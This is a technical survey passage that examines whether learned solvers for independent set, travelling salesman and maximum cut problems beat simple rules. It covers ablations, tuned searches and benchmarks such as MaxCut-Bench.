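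Wu and colleagues checked how often LTFT followed the greedy rule of picking a vertex with the smallest degree in the remaining graph. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of at least 30, it did so in more than 85% of steps, with one exception among the sparser graphs. On large, dense Barabási–Albert graphs, it did so in more than 75%. Some agreement would occur by chance, especially near the end, when few vertices remain and many have the same degree, so the set sizes are more revealing. Where LTFT followed the rule less often, it found smaller sets than the rule did, which suggests that its departures from the rule were mostly mistakes.

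### Serialization

This check works only for solvers that choose vertices one at a time. DIFUSCO scores all the vertices at once, and ReduMIS adds and removes them repeatedly. To compare such solvers with the greedy rule, Wu and colleagues introduced serialization, which turns a finished set into a sequence of choices:

1. Among the vertices in the set, find the one with the smallest degree in the current graph. Break ties at random.
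2. Record whether any other vertex in the graph, inside or outside the set, has a smaller degree. If none does, the greedy rule could have made the same choice.
3. Delete the vertex and its neighbours from the graph.
4. Repeat until every vertex in the set has a place in the sequence.

Because of the random ties, Wu and colleagues ran this 100 times for each set and kept the sequence that agreed most with the greedy rule. They then calculated agreement separately for each third of the sequence.

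The seven-vertex graph shows what the method can detect. The greedy rule's set, {1, 5}, agrees with the rule at both steps. The best set, {2, 3, 4}, has to start with a vertex of degree 4, which disagrees with the rule because vertex 1 has degree 3. Deleting that vertex and its neighbours leaves the other two members with no neighbours, so both remaining steps agree.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the sets from the best solvers. Both versions of KaMIS, iSCO and Learning What to Defer agreed with the greedy rule relatively rarely in the first third, much more in the middle, and almost always in the last. LTFT, like the rule itself, generally had high agreement throughout. DIFUSCO and PCQO had low agreement throughout, particularly on Erdős–Rényi graphs. This fits their large gains from local search, since they had missed improvements that a simple rule would have found.

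Serialization describes only the finished solution, so the "first third" may not contain the vertices a solver chose first. For Learning What to Defer, Wu and colleagues could check this using the actual order of the rounds, and agreement with the greedy rule again rose from start to finish. The pattern suggests that the difficult choices come early and that the greedy rule can handle the rest. It does not show which early choices are good, and a useful network would have to learn this.

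Wu and colleagues go further and describe LTFT as reasoning similarly to the greedy rule. Their evidence is about LTFT's choices, but very different computations can lead to the same choice. Other researchers have looked for more direct evidence of the computation in networks that build routes.

### What routing networks represent

The simplest greedy rule for tours is nearest neighbour, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. On random cities, its tours are typically about 25% longer than the shortest possible. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied three networks that also choose one city at a time: AM, POMO and LEHD. Each network represents a city as a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained linear models, called probes, to predict facts about the tour from these numbers. If such a simple model succeeds, the network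 must have encoded the information in a form that is easy to read out.

One probe predicted the distance from the current city to a candidate. On 20-city instances, it explained none of the variation in distance using a network's initial representation, but 94% using LEHD's final one. A second probe had to distinguish the next city in the best tour from a nearby city that was not next in that tour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance alone scored about 0.5, the final representations of AM and POMO scored 0.76, and LEHD's scored 0.86. All three networks therefore contain information about when the nearest city is the wrong choice.

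Because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, Zhang, Cao and colleagues also altered LEHD's final representation. On 100-city instances, LEHD had an optimality gap of 0.57%. Keeping only two of the representation's 128 numbers raised the gap to 0.65%, while setting only those two to zero raised it to 60.43%. Setting just one of the two to zero raised it to no more than 1.80%, so each could largely compensate for the loss of the other.

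This makes LEHD look simpler than it is. The altered numbers come just before the output, where a linear formula turns each city's 128 numbers into one score. Two of those 128 can account for the score no matter how complicated the earlier calculation was.

### Turning networks into short programs

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, tried to reproduce the decisions of POMO and LEHD with readable code. A language model writes short programs that each score the possible next stops by some rule. A small network, the router, sets each program's weight at each step. When the combined programs choose a different stop from the original network, the language model receives examples of these failures and revises the programs.

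On the travelling salesman problem, the programs and the original network chose the same next city in 94% to 95% of steps. Nearest neighbour matches about 83% of the decisions in the good tours that Duan and colleagues analysed. If the two figures are comparable, the programs reproduce about two thirds of the decisions that nearest neighbour misses. Agreement was 85% to 87% for vehicle routing, where vehicles with limited capacity serve customers from a depot.

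Small disagreements add up over a tour. If each step independently had a 94% chance of agreement, only about one 100-city tour in 500 would match the network's exactly. When the programs and networks each built a single tour greedily, the programs' tours were 2.6% to 3.8% longer. When both also used search, the difference was only 0.03% to 0.34%. The comparison with search is weaker evidence that the programs are faithful to the networks, because search can repair the steps where they disagree.

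Some of POMO's programs favour cities on the outer edge of the map early in the tour, or isolated cities that would require a long detour later. Others leave cities near the start until last, so that the return to the start is short. Duan and colleagues tested some of these explanations by changing the instance, for example by making a city less isolated. In the three main tests, the original network's preference for that city fell in 76% to 84% of cases, as the programs predicted.

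In a simplified version for 100-city tours, eight programs with 51 statements in total came within 0.58% of POMO's tour length after search. For LEHD, ten programs with 49 statements came within 0.33%. These programs explain only part of each solver's behaviour, because they still depend on the router, a neural network that nobody has translated into code. The match can also fail on other instances. On 500-city tours built greedily, POMO's programs produced tours 14.6% shorter than POMO's own, so they are a poor description of what POMO does at that size, even though they solve it better.

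### Is learning a known rule a failure?

A network that has learned the degree-based greedy rule is not a clear case of heuristic hacking, because the network itself makes the choices and has not memorised any solutions. LTFT's network was not programmed to prefer vertices with few neighbours, but learned to do so from feedback about set sizes. This is a modest success, and the same ability could be useful on problems with no known good rule.

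It is weak evidence of that ability, though. LTFT's solver was designed to add one vertex at a time and delete its neighbours, so the network only had to rank the remaining vertices. A vertex's degree is also one of the easiest things for a graph network to compute, because these networks combine information from neighbours. A trained network that matches the greedy rule has little practical value as a solver, because the rule needs no training and no graphics processor.

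Replacing LTFT's network with random numbers would not reveal whether it had learned only the degree-based rule, because a network that had would still easily beat random numbers. With random numbers, the solver would pick any remaining vertex at random. Wu and colleagues tried this on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 30,000 vertices and average degree 100. Random picking found 1,386 vertices, while the degree-based rule found 1,817.

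A network has learned something beyond the rule if its departures from the rule improve the solution. LTFT's departures mostly did not. Learning What to Defer found larger sets than the rule on most of the Erdős–Rényi graphs but much smaller ones on the RB graphs, so whatever it learned did not help on every kind of graph. Of the three, the evidence is strongest for LEHD. Its 0.57% gap on random 100-city instances is far smaller than nearest neighbour's, and it built those tours one city at a time, with no local search to repair them.

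## Travelling salesman heatmaps: how much of the score comes from the search

LEHD reaches its small gap on 100 cities without local search. On instances with hundreds or thousands of cities, many learned solvers instead pass a heatmap to a search that improves complete tours. Researchers have tested this combination by replacing the learned heatmap with a simple formula or with one that contains no information. The gap rose above 2,000% in one experiment but stayed near 1% in later ones.

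### One heatmap from many groups of cities

Fu, Qiu and Zha (2020) introduced the combination in *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances*. They trained a network to imitate optimal tours from the exact solver Concorde on 990,000 small random instances. For their larger tests, they used a network trained on 50-city instances.

To build a heatmap for 10,000 cities, their program repeatedly picks a city, groups it with its 49 nearest neighbours, and enlarges the group to fill a unit square. The network then scores the edges within the group. The program continues until every city has been in at least five groups. An edge's final score is its average over all the groups that contain both of its ends. This avoids having to compute optimal tours for large training instances.

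### A tree search that works by local search

Monte Carlo tree search is best known from programs for games such as Go, where it explores a tree of possible moves. Fu and colleagues' version is in effect a guided local search on complete tours. It changes a tour using k-opt moves, which generalise 2-opt by replacing k edges instead of two.

The search runs as follows:

1. It builds a starting tour one city at a time. Unvisited cities with higher heatmap scores have a somewhat better chance of coming next.
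2. It applies 2-opt until no swap shortens the tour.
3. It samples larger moves, with k up to 10. Each new edge in a move is a random choice, weighted by the edge potential defined below.
4. When a move shortens the tour, the search keeps it and raises the weights of the edges it added.
5. When a long run of samples brings no improvement, the search starts again from a new tour. It returns the best tour found within the time limit.

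The potential of the edge from city i to city j is

Z_ij = W_ij / Ω_i + α √( ln(M + 1) / (Q_ij + 1) ).

The weight W_ij starts at 100 times the edge's heatmap score, and Ω_i is the average weight of the edges at city i. M counts the moves the search has tried, and Q_ij counts how often it has tried this edge. The first term favours edges with high scores, and the second favours edges the search has rarely tried. The constant α, which Fu and colleagues set to 1, controls the balance between them.

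The first term, which comes from the heatmap, is usually much larger than the second. Suppose the scores at one city in a 1,000-city instance add up to 1, and one edge has a score of 0.8. Its weight is 80 and the average weight is about 0.1, so the first term is about 800. After a million moves, the second term is only 3.7 for an edge the search has never tried.

The heatmap also limits which edges the search can use. The search discards every edge with a score below 0.0001, and its larger moves can add only edges with a weight of at least 1, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.01 at the start of the search.

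### An ablation with a uniform heatmap

Fu and colleagues tested the solver on 128 instances with 500 cities, 128 with 1,000 and 16 with 10,000. Its gaps were 2.54%, 3.22% and 4.39% respectively. Later researchers reused these instances, so most of the results below for 10,000 cities come from only 16 instances.

Fu and colleagues then ran the search without the network, giving every edge the same probability. The gaps rose to 1,398%, 2,074% and 1,293%. On 20 cities, where the full solver had found optimal tours, the gap was 109%. They took this as clear proof that the heatmap was valuable. Taken at face value, these gaps would mean that the network was responsible for almost all of the solver's performance.

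### SoftDist, a heatmap from one formula

A uniform heatmap is a very weak baseline, because it treats a city next door and a city on the far side of the map alike. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried a heatmap that uses distances but no network. Their method, SoftDist, gives the edge from i to j the score

Φ_ij = e^(−d_ij/τ) / Σ_k e^(−d_ik/τ),

where d is distance and the sum runs over all cities k other than i. The scores at each city add up to 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how quickly they fall as distance grows.

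For 500 cities, Xia and colleagues set τ to 0.0066. For a city with only three possible neighbours, at distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the exponentials would be 0.0483, 0.0106 and 0.0005. Dividing each by their sum gives scores of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Every extra 0.01 of distance divides the score by about 4.5.

Xia and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect such a simple rule to compete. The search is slow, and its result gives no gradient for adjusting a network's parameters. Researchers therefore train heatmap networks on a substitute goal, such as reproducing the edges of optimal tours, but a heatmap that does well on that goal may not help the search. SoftDist has only one parameter, the temperature, so Xia and colleagues could run the full search on practice instances at many temperatures and keep the best one. The best temperature was 0.0051 for 1,000 cities and 0.0018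 for 10,000, a drop roughly in line with the shrinking distances between neighbours.

The comparison covers SoftDist and four learned heatmaps, all with the same default search settings: Att-GCN (Fu and colleagues' network), DIMES, UTSP and DIFUSCO. DIMES was trained by reinforcement learning. UTSP was trained without example solutions, using a formula that rewards short, closed tours. The last three columns of the table show the Score, a comparison with LKH-3.

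| Heatmap | Gap, 500 cities | Gap, 1,000 | Gap, 10,000 | Score, 500 | Score, 1,000 | Score, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att-GCN | 1.64% | 2.37% | 3.80% | 0.74% | 3.87% | 24.66% |
| DIMES | 1.77% | 2.44% | 3.23% | 0.68% | 3.75% | 28.99% |
| UTSP | 3.41% | 4.40% | – | 0.35% | 2.08% | – |
| DIFUSCO | 0.51% | 1.18% | 2.77% | 2.39% | 7.78% | 33.82% |
| SoftDist | 1.44% | 2.20% | 3.13% | 0.84% | 4.17% | 29.88% |

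SoftDist beat three of the four networks at every size they could handle, though its leads over Att-GCN and DIMES were only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. DIFUSCO beat SoftDist at every size, by nearly one percentage point at 500 cities, but producing its heatmaps took 2.2 times as long as the search at 500 cities and 3.6 times as long at 1,000. SoftDist produced its heatmaps in less than a tenth of a second.

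### The Score ratio against LKH-3

The tree search and LKH-3 are close relatives. Both are hand-written C++ programs that improve tours with k-opt moves and adjust their choice of edges as they go. Xia and colleagues therefore ran both on the same processor, with the same number of threads and the same search time, and defined

Score = (gap of LKH-3) / (gap of the tree search).

A Score of 100% means the heatmap method and LKH-3 do equally well, and a lower Score means LKH-3 does better. No heatmap reached 10% at 500 or 1,000 cities. Since SoftDist had a gap of 1.44% and a Score of 0.84% at 500 cities, LKH-3's gap must have been about 0.012%. The same calculation gives about 0.09% at 1,000 cities and 0.94% at 10,000.

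The ratio exaggerates the difference on easier instances. As LKH-3 approaches the optimum, the Score falls towards zero however good the other tour is. A solver with a gap of 0.1% would score only 12% against LKH-3 at 500 cities, although its tours would be excellent for most purposes. The ranking is still clear, and the comparison favoured the networks, because Xia and colleagues gave LKH-3 only as much time as the search took, excluding the time needed to produce the heatmaps.

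### A heatmap with no information, and a dispute about it

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison at 500 and 1,000 cities, using UTSP's published search settings instead, and added a heatmap in which every score was 10^−10, effectively zero. At 500 cities, this heatmap's gap was 1.06%, which was better than UTSP (1.09%) and DIMES (1.26%) and slightly worse than DIFUSCO (0.90%). At 1,000 cities, its gap was 1.85%, which was better only than DIMES but only 0.29 percentage points behind DIFUSCO.

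Every solver except DIFUSCO also did better than it had with the default settings, in less than half the search time. Changing the settings cut UTSP's gap at 500 cities from 3.41% to 1.09%. Replacing UTSP's heatmap with near-zeros then reduced the gap by another 0.03 percentage points.

The weight rule may help explain how the search works without a guide. In Fu and colleagues' version, a move that shortens the tour by 0.1% adds about 0.01 to the weight of each edge it introduces, which is negligible if that weight started at 80. But when all the weights start at 10^−8, the same increase makes those edges a million times heavier than the rest. The search would then quickly build its own record of which edges have helped.

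Min (2024), one of UTSP's creators, disputed the conclusions in *Comment on paper*. Min pointed out that UTSP's running times included reading and writing heatmap files, while SoftDist's did not. Xia and colleagues had also tuned SoftDist's temperature but left the other methods untuned. With the UTSP search settings, UTSP beat SoftDist at 1,000 cities in nearly the same time, with a gap of 1.65% against 1.73%.

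Xia and colleagues replied on their code page that UTSP had the largest gaps in the main comparison regardless of the file times. They wrote that they had run the other settings to show that a heatmap matters less once the search is well tuned, and the zero heatmap's win over UTSP at 500 cities supported this. Min's numbers rule out the claim that SoftDist beats UTSP under all settings. But a lead of 0.08 points, with settings chosen by UTSP's creators, is weak evidence for Min's broader conclusion that neural heatmaps guide the search better. The complaint about tuning was harder to dismiss, because answering it required tuning the search separately for each heatmap.

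### Tuning the search for each heatmap

Pan, Wang and colleagues did this tuning in *Beyond the Heatmap* (2026). The search has six main settings, including the largest k, the number of candidate edges at each city, and α. Another setting determines whether the candidates are the edges with the highest heatmap scores or the shortest edges. For each heatmap and size, Pan and colleagues tried the possible combinations on practice instances and used the best one on the test instances.

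They also added their own baseline, a nearest-neighbour prior called GT-Prior. They counted how often the edges of optimal or near-optimal tours lead to a city's nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on. With 500 cities, the shares for the five nearest were 44.0%, 25.6%, 13.3%, 7.3% and 4.1%, or 94% in total. The heatmap gives each edge the share for its rank, so a city's nearest neighbour always gets 0.44 and its second nearest 0.256, however far away they are.

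Pan and colleagues call this heatmap parameter-free. It does involve a little learning, since the shares come from solved instances, but the learned part is only a list of about two dozen numbers. The list hardly changes with instance size; the nearest neighbour's share is 43.8% with 1,000 cities and 44.2% with 10,000.

The table gives the gaps with the tuned tree search and, for 1,000 cities, with two simpler decoders. Fast-T2T is a newer and faster diffusion-based model. Pan and colleagues report two different gaps for DIMES at 500 cities, so the table has no entry there.

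| Heatmap | Tree search, 500 cities | Tree search, 1,000 | Tree search, 10,000 | 2-opt, 1,000 | Greedy, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.66% | 1.16% | 3.80% | – | – |
| Att-GCN | 0.69% | 1.09% | 3.03% | 7.16% | 119.11% |
| DIMES | – | 1.11% | 3.06% | 8.15% | 311.72% |
| UTSP | 0.90% | 1.53% | – | 8.28% | 70.70% |
| SoftDist | 0.43% | 0.80% | 2.95% | 7.34% | 25.69% |
| Nearest-neighbour prior | 0.50% | 0.85% | 2.14% | 7.77% | 74.99% |
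| DIFUSCO | 0.33% | 0.53% | 2.37% | 5.45% | 59.61% |
| Fast-T2T | 0.12% | 0.65% | 4.22% | 3.48% | 11.98% |

The tuned results address Min's complaint, but even with its own best settings, UTSP trailed both SoftDist and the zero heatmap at 500 and 1,000 cities. A heatmap can be worse than none because its scores influence which edges the search tries, so wrong scores waste search time.

The stronger the decoder, the less the choice of heatmap matters. At 1,000 cities, the gaps to the optimum ranged from 12% to 312% with greedy decoding, from 3.5% to 8.3% with 2-opt, and from 0.5% to 1.5% with the tuned tree search. DIFUSCO's heatmap, decoded greedily, gave tours 60% longer than the optimum. The tree search reduced that gap to 0.53%, but it reached 1.16% with no heatmap. The ranking of heatmaps also changes with the decoder. SoftDist beat DIFUSCO under greedy decoding, and Fast-T2T was best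 with greedy decoding and 2-opt but not with the tree search. Because a heatmap's quality depends partly on the search that uses it, later benchmarks pair several networks with several searches.

Bad search settings can worsen results far more than a bad heatmap. During tuning at 10,000 cities, the gap for the same DIMES heatmap ranged from 4.86% with the best settings to 91.31% with the worst. Comparisons that use the same default settings for every heatmap may mostly measure which heatmap happens to suit those settings.

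An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024), reports that under the best settings for every learned heatmap it tested at 500 cities, the search took the five shortest edges at each city as candidates rather than using the heatmap to choose them. The networks' scores affected only the starting tours and the choice among those candidates. At 1,000 cities, the same was true of all the learned heatmaps except DIFUSCO's.

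### Hand-written changes to the heatmaps

Some of the performance that earlier papers credited to heatmaps came from post-processing. DIMES keeps only the five highest scores at each city and sharpens the differences between them. UTSP keeps the top 20. DIFUSCO's post-processing combines the network's scores with the distances between cities and removes low values. For 10,000 cities, it first decodes the heatmap greedily and improves the result with 2-opt, so the heatmap passed to the tree search contains information from a locally improved tour.

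Pan and colleagues ran the default search on heatmaps without these changes and then with them:

| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIMES | 2.50% → 1.57% | 9.07% → 2.30% | 15.87% → 3.05% |
| UTSP | 4.50% → 3.14% | 6.30% → 4.20% | – |
| DIFUSCO | 2.33% → 0.45% | 0.66% → 1.07% | 45.20% → 2.69% |

At 10,000 cities, post-processing changes DIFUSCO's gap by 42.5 points, many times the difference between any two heatmaps in the tuned comparison. Pan and colleagues conclude that papers in this area tend to overstate what the networks have learned, and recommend that researchers report results with and without post-processing.

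Some of these steps are more suspect than others. Keeping only the top five scores at each city adds no outside knowledge, because the scores come from the network. It mainly keeps the search from spending time on hopeless edges. Mixing in distances or a 2-opt tour does add outside knowledge, because that information is available without any network. The table can't separate these effects, since Pan and colleagues removed all of each solver's post-processing at once. At 1,000 cities, DIFUSCO's unaltered heatmap did better than its processed one and, with default settings, beat every other heatmap in the table, which also counts in the network's favour.

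### Why the uniform heatmap failed so badly

Without a heatmap, Fu and colleagues' search had a gap of 2,074% at 1,000 cities, while Pan and colleagues' search had a gap of 1.16%. Part of the explanation is that the zero heatmap removes the network's information but not the distances. Pan and colleagues' tuned search took its candidates from the five shortest edges at each city, or the 20 shortest for 10,000 cities. This helps the search a lot, because a city's five nearest neighbours account for 94% of the connections in good tours. Fu and colleagues' search took its candidates from the heatmap, and a uniform heatmap does not favour near cities over far ones.

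A side result from Pan and colleagues supports this. They used SoftDist's temperature for 10,000 cities on smaller instances, where it is far too low and gives nearly the whole score to the nearest city. The gap was 0.65% at 500 cities but 74.24% at 1,000. According to the list of best settings, SoftDist's search chose candidates by distance at 500 cities and by heatmap score at 1,000. If Pan and colleagues kept those settings for this test, the search found good tours with a bad heatmap only when it chose candidates by distance.

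Distance-based candidates can't be the whole explanation. The default settings allow up to 1,000 candidates per city, which excludes nothing on a 1,000-city instance. *Beyond the Heatmap* reports that the zero heatmap still had a gap of only about 5.5% with these settings.

The result for 20 cities is even harder to explain by a poor choice of candidates. Running 2-opt from many random starts would find the best tour of 20 cities almost every time, yet Fu and colleagues report tours more than twice the optimal length. At 500 and 1,000 cities, their tours averaged about 0.50 in length per city, compared with about 0.52 for a random tour, so the search seems to have made almost no improving moves.

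The rule that discards edges with scores below 0.0001 could have caused this. If the uniform value was below that cutoff, the rule would have blocked every move and left only the random starting tours. The near-zero heatmap Xia and colleagues used was far below the cutoff, so the search they ran can't have applied the same rule. This explanation is a guess, and it does not fit the result for 10,000 cities, where the tours averaged only 0.10 per city.

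Whatever the exact cause, the ablation measured how badly this search fails without a usable candidate list. Either a learned heatmap or a table of distances can supply that list.

### Where the learned heatmaps stay ahead

DIFUSCO kept its advantage after the tuning at the two smaller sizes. Its gap was 0.33% at 500 cities, compared with 0.66% for the zero heatmap, and 0.53% at 1,000 cities, compared with 1.16%. Fast-T2T's gap at 500 cities was smaller still, at 0.12%. The nearest-neighbour prior removed only about a quarter of the zero heatmap's gap at each size. The two networks have learned something about good tours that distances and neighbour ranks don't contain, and it still helps when combined with the search.

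Pan and colleagues also tested instances from TSPLIB, whose cities are not spread evenly. With settings tuned on random instances, DIFUSCO had a gap of 2.38% on medium-sized TSPLIB instances (500 to 2,000 cities), compared with 10.08% for the nearest-neighbour prior and 15.24% for the zero heatmap. When they tuned the settings on TSPLIB itself, the gaps shrank to 0.35%, 0.55% and 1.18%. Tuning on the test instances makes every solver look better than it is, so the first set of gaps is the better guide to performance on a new problem. A good heatmap seems to make the search less sensitive to unsuitable settings.

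The advantage does not extend to 10,000 cities, where the prior's gap was 2.14% and DIFUSCO's was 2.37%. But with a different tuning method, the two were level, at 2.07% and 2.06%, according to *Beyond the Heatmap*. DIFUSCO's results also relied on a network trained on 10,000-city instances. When Pan and colleagues used the network trained on 500 cities instead, its gap at 10,000 cities rose to 5.27%, worse than using no heatmap. The prior's gap did not change when they took its shares from 500-city tours.

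On random instances with clusters and holes, DIFUSCO did better than the prior at 1,000 cities but worse at 500 and 10,000. The differences at 10,000 were large. On clustered cities, for example, DIFUSCO's gap was 1.96% and the prior's was 0.35%.

DIFUSCO's tuned results also do not count the minutes it takes to produce its heatmaps, since the comparison gives every heatmap the same search time. A search without a network could use those minutes to look for better tours. Pan and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of DIFUSCO's lead would remain.

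### Good tours by any means

Pan and colleagues are critical of learned heatmaps, but they describe the motivation of this line of research as "to better solve large-scale TSP by any means". On that view, a network that halves a small gap and a better-tuned search are both worth having.

By that standard, however, the solvers also have to compete with LKH-3. In the results that Xia and colleagues compiled, a quick version of LKH-3 solved all the 500-city test instances in about three minutes, with an average gap that rounds to 0.00%. DIFUSCO and its search took more than five minutes and had a gap of 0.51%. These timings come from different machines, but the Score, which Xia and colleagues measured on one machine, also favours LKH-3.

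Fu and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to outperform solvers without learning. They wanted a method that could carry over to other problems, and they deliberately left two of the most effective hand-written rules for tours out of their search because those rules depend on expert knowledge. Xia and colleagues argue that the combination of heatmap and search also fails by this standard, because a search built on k-opt moves is itself expert knowledge about tours.

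A heatmap solver can still be a useful research step if it doesn't beat LKH-3 or transfer to new problems. For example, researchers might add a learned heatmap to LKH-3 and claim an improvement over LKH-3 alone. Testing that claim would require the kind of ablation that most of the original papers lacked.

### A network that builds tours without a search

Min and Gomes (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, removed the search altogether. Their network takes all the cities as input and, in a single pass, outputs a table that scores each city for each position in the tour. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, then assigns one city to each position so that the total score is as high as possible, which always gives a valid tour. This algorithm is hand-written, but it doesn't use distances or shorten the tour, so the quality of the tour comes from the network.

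The training needs no example solutions. During training, the table holds fractions instead of firm assignments, and the network learns to minimise

L = Σ d_ij h_ij,

where h_ij measures how strongly the table places city j directly after city i. If every assignment were firm, h_ij would be 1 for the edges of the tour and 0 for all others, and L would be exactly the tour's length. Min and Gomes trained a separate network for each size, on between 1.5 and 5 million random instances.

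| Method | 100 cities | 200 cities | 500 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 24.77% | 25.87% | 26.05% |
| Christofides | 12.12% | 12.75% | 13.30% |
| 2-opt | 12.13% | 11.72% | 11.29% |
| Network, one pass | 5.55% | 9.18% | 13.30% |
| Network, best of many passes | 4.39% | 8.25% | 12.11% |

Christofides is the 1970s method that guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length. The network clearly beat it at 100 and 200 cities and matched it at 500. One pass takes about 6 milliseconds per 500-city instance when a GPU processes 512 instances at once. For the last row, Min and Gomes ran several saved versions of the network, with random variation inside each, and kept the shortest tour.

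The network's large lead over nearest neighbour is good evidence that it has learned to arrange a whole tour, because no later step could have repaired a bad arrangement. The network is much less impressive as a solver, because its gap more than doubles between 100 and 500 cities and some of the baselines are weak. On Xia and colleagues' 500-city instances, a simple rule called farthest insertion had a gap of 10.57%. This rule starts with a small tour and repeatedly adds the city farthest from it, where the detour is shortest. Pan and colleagues' 2-opt runs also did better than the one in the table, with a gap of 5.99% when they started from the nearest-neighbour prior.

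LEHD's gap at 100 cities was about a tenth of that of Min and Gomes's network. But LEHD runs its network again for every city it adds, so each choice can depend on the tour so far, while Min and Gomes's network outputs all the positions at once.

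## Benchmarks that test the network apart from the search

Researchers ran most of these ablations on a few solvers at a time, often years after the original papers appeared. Several groups have since built benchmarks that make such comparisons routine by running many learned solvers with shared code. Some let a researcher change either the network or the search while keeping the other fixed. One of the benchmarks grew out of an ablation on the maximum cut problem, in which a two-term formula did about as well as a graph neural network.

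### Maximum cut and tabu search

In the general form of the maximum cut problem, the edges have weights, and the best split of the vertices into two groups is the one with the largest total weight between the groups. If S is one of the groups, the value of the split is

f(S) = Σ w(u,v),

where the sum runs over all edges with one end u in S and the other end v outside it. In an unweighted graph, f(S) is simply the number of edges between the groups. Every split is valid, so a solver never has to repair its answer as it does with tours.

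The simplest change to a split is to flip a vertex, which means moving it to the other group. A flip gains the weight of the vertex's edges to its old group and loses the weight of its edges to the new one. The reversible greedy method starts from a random split and repeatedly makes the flip with the largest net gain until no flip helps.

Reversible greedy can stop too early. In a square with an edge along each side, the best split puts opposite corners together and cuts all four edges. Suppose the search starts with the two top corners in one group and the two bottom corners in the other, which cuts two edges. Flipping any corner would add one edge to the cut and remove another, so reversible greedy stops there. Tabu search, another classical method, makes the best available flip even when it gains nothing. If it flips the top-left corner, the bottom-left corner is then in the same group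 as both its neighbours, and flipping that corner gives the best split.

A search that accepts worsening flips could undo them immediately and keep returning to the same solutions. Tabu search therefore forbids flipping a vertex again for a fixed number of steps, called the tabu tenure. In the standard version, the tenure is the only setting.

### A graph network replaced by linear regression

*Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2023) analysed ECO-DQN, a solver that Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2020. At each step, ECO-DQN's graph neural network scores every vertex, and the solver flips the one with the highest score, even if this makes the cut smaller. The network receives seven hand-designed features for each vertex. Two of them, the gain from flipping the vertex and the number of steps since its last flip, are the ones tabu search uses. The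 original paper compared ECO-DQN with several strong solvers but not with tabu search.

Nath and Kuhnle kept those two features, dropped the other five, and replaced the network with linear regression. Their solver, SoftTabu, scores a vertex v by

score(v) = a · gain(v) + b · t(v) + c,

where t(v) is the number of steps since its last flip. Reinforcement learning sets the constants, with nearly the same reward as in ECO-DQN. If b is positive, a recent flip makes a vertex less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

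On graphs with up to 200 vertices, ECO-DQN and SoftTabu performed almost equally well, and both usually found the best-known cut. Nath and Kuhnle then tested larger graphs from GSET, a standard collection. Its skew graphs have unevenly spread connections, and its toroidal graphs are grids that wrap round at the edges. The table gives the average cut as a percentage of the best-known one, for solvers trained on random graphs with 200 vertices. S2V-DQN is the older network that also appeared in the independent-set comparisons.

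| Test graphs | Tabu search | S2V-DQN | ECO-DQN | SoftTabu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 800 vertices | 98.9% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Toroidal, 800 | 95.1% | 91.9% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Skew, 800 | 96.0% | 75.2% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Random, 2,000 | 95.3% | 91.9% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Toroidal, 2,000 | 91.5% | 92.3% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Skew, 2,000 | 94.9% | 69.4% | 86.4% | 96.5% |

ECO-DQN was slightly better than SoftTabu on random graphs, the type it had trained on, and worse on the other two types. It fell furthest behind on skew graphs, where it kept flipping the same few vertices. Training it on small skew graphs raised its score on the large ones from 86.4% to 94.5%, but SoftTabu scored 96.5% without that training.

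The linear model is a tougher baseline than the random numbers in the independent-set test, because it contains the main idea of a good classical method. However, the ablation both replaced the network and dropped five features, so either change could have caused the differences. Nath and Kuhnle also found that ECO-DQN and SoftTabu choose the flip with the largest gain at very different rates. ECO-DQN's network had therefore learned a different strategy from SoftTabu's, but it helped only on random graphs.

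They also compared SoftTabu with GNNSAT on satisfiability problems. Both solvers change one variable at a time, and GNNSAT uses a graph network to choose which. On random formulas with 50 variables, SoftTabu solved 96% and GNNSAT 84%. GNNSAT needed slightly fewer steps on average for one of the four types of formula, 116 against 126, and more for the rest. Counting steps instead of seconds favoured GNNSAT, because each of its steps requires running a network. GNNSAT's results came from its original paper, so the two solvers did not work on exactly the same formulas.

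### MaxCut-Bench

*A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2024) extended the comparison to more solvers and graphs. Its open-source suite, MaxCut-Bench, contains weighted and unweighted graphs with 70 to 2,000 vertices. Some come from standard random models, and others are harder instances from physics and GSET. The study uses the best cuts found by two solvers modelled on physical annealing as references, since no other method it tested exceeded them.

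The suite compares several learned solvers with the classical methods they resemble. Like forward greedy, S2V-DQN adds vertices to one group and never removes them, but a network chooses each vertex. LS-DQN is reversible greedy with a network that decides when to stop. ECO-DQN's counterpart is tabu search. The table gives results for some of the 800-vertex graphs, again as percentages of the reference.

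| Test graphs | Forward greedy | S2V-DQN | Reversible greedy | LS-DQN | Tabu search | SoftTabu | ECO-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSET random, unweighted | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| GSET random, weighted | 85.6% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| GSET skew, weighted | 86.3% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GSET toroidal, weighted | 83.8% | 96.0% | 79.3% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

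Networks improved the weak searches. LS-DQN beat reversible greedy on all 16 types of graph in the full comparison, by as much as 17 percentage points on the toroidal graphs. Tabu search, which used no network, did better than both. ECO-DQN beat tabu search on two types of graph, tied with it on five and lost to it on nine.

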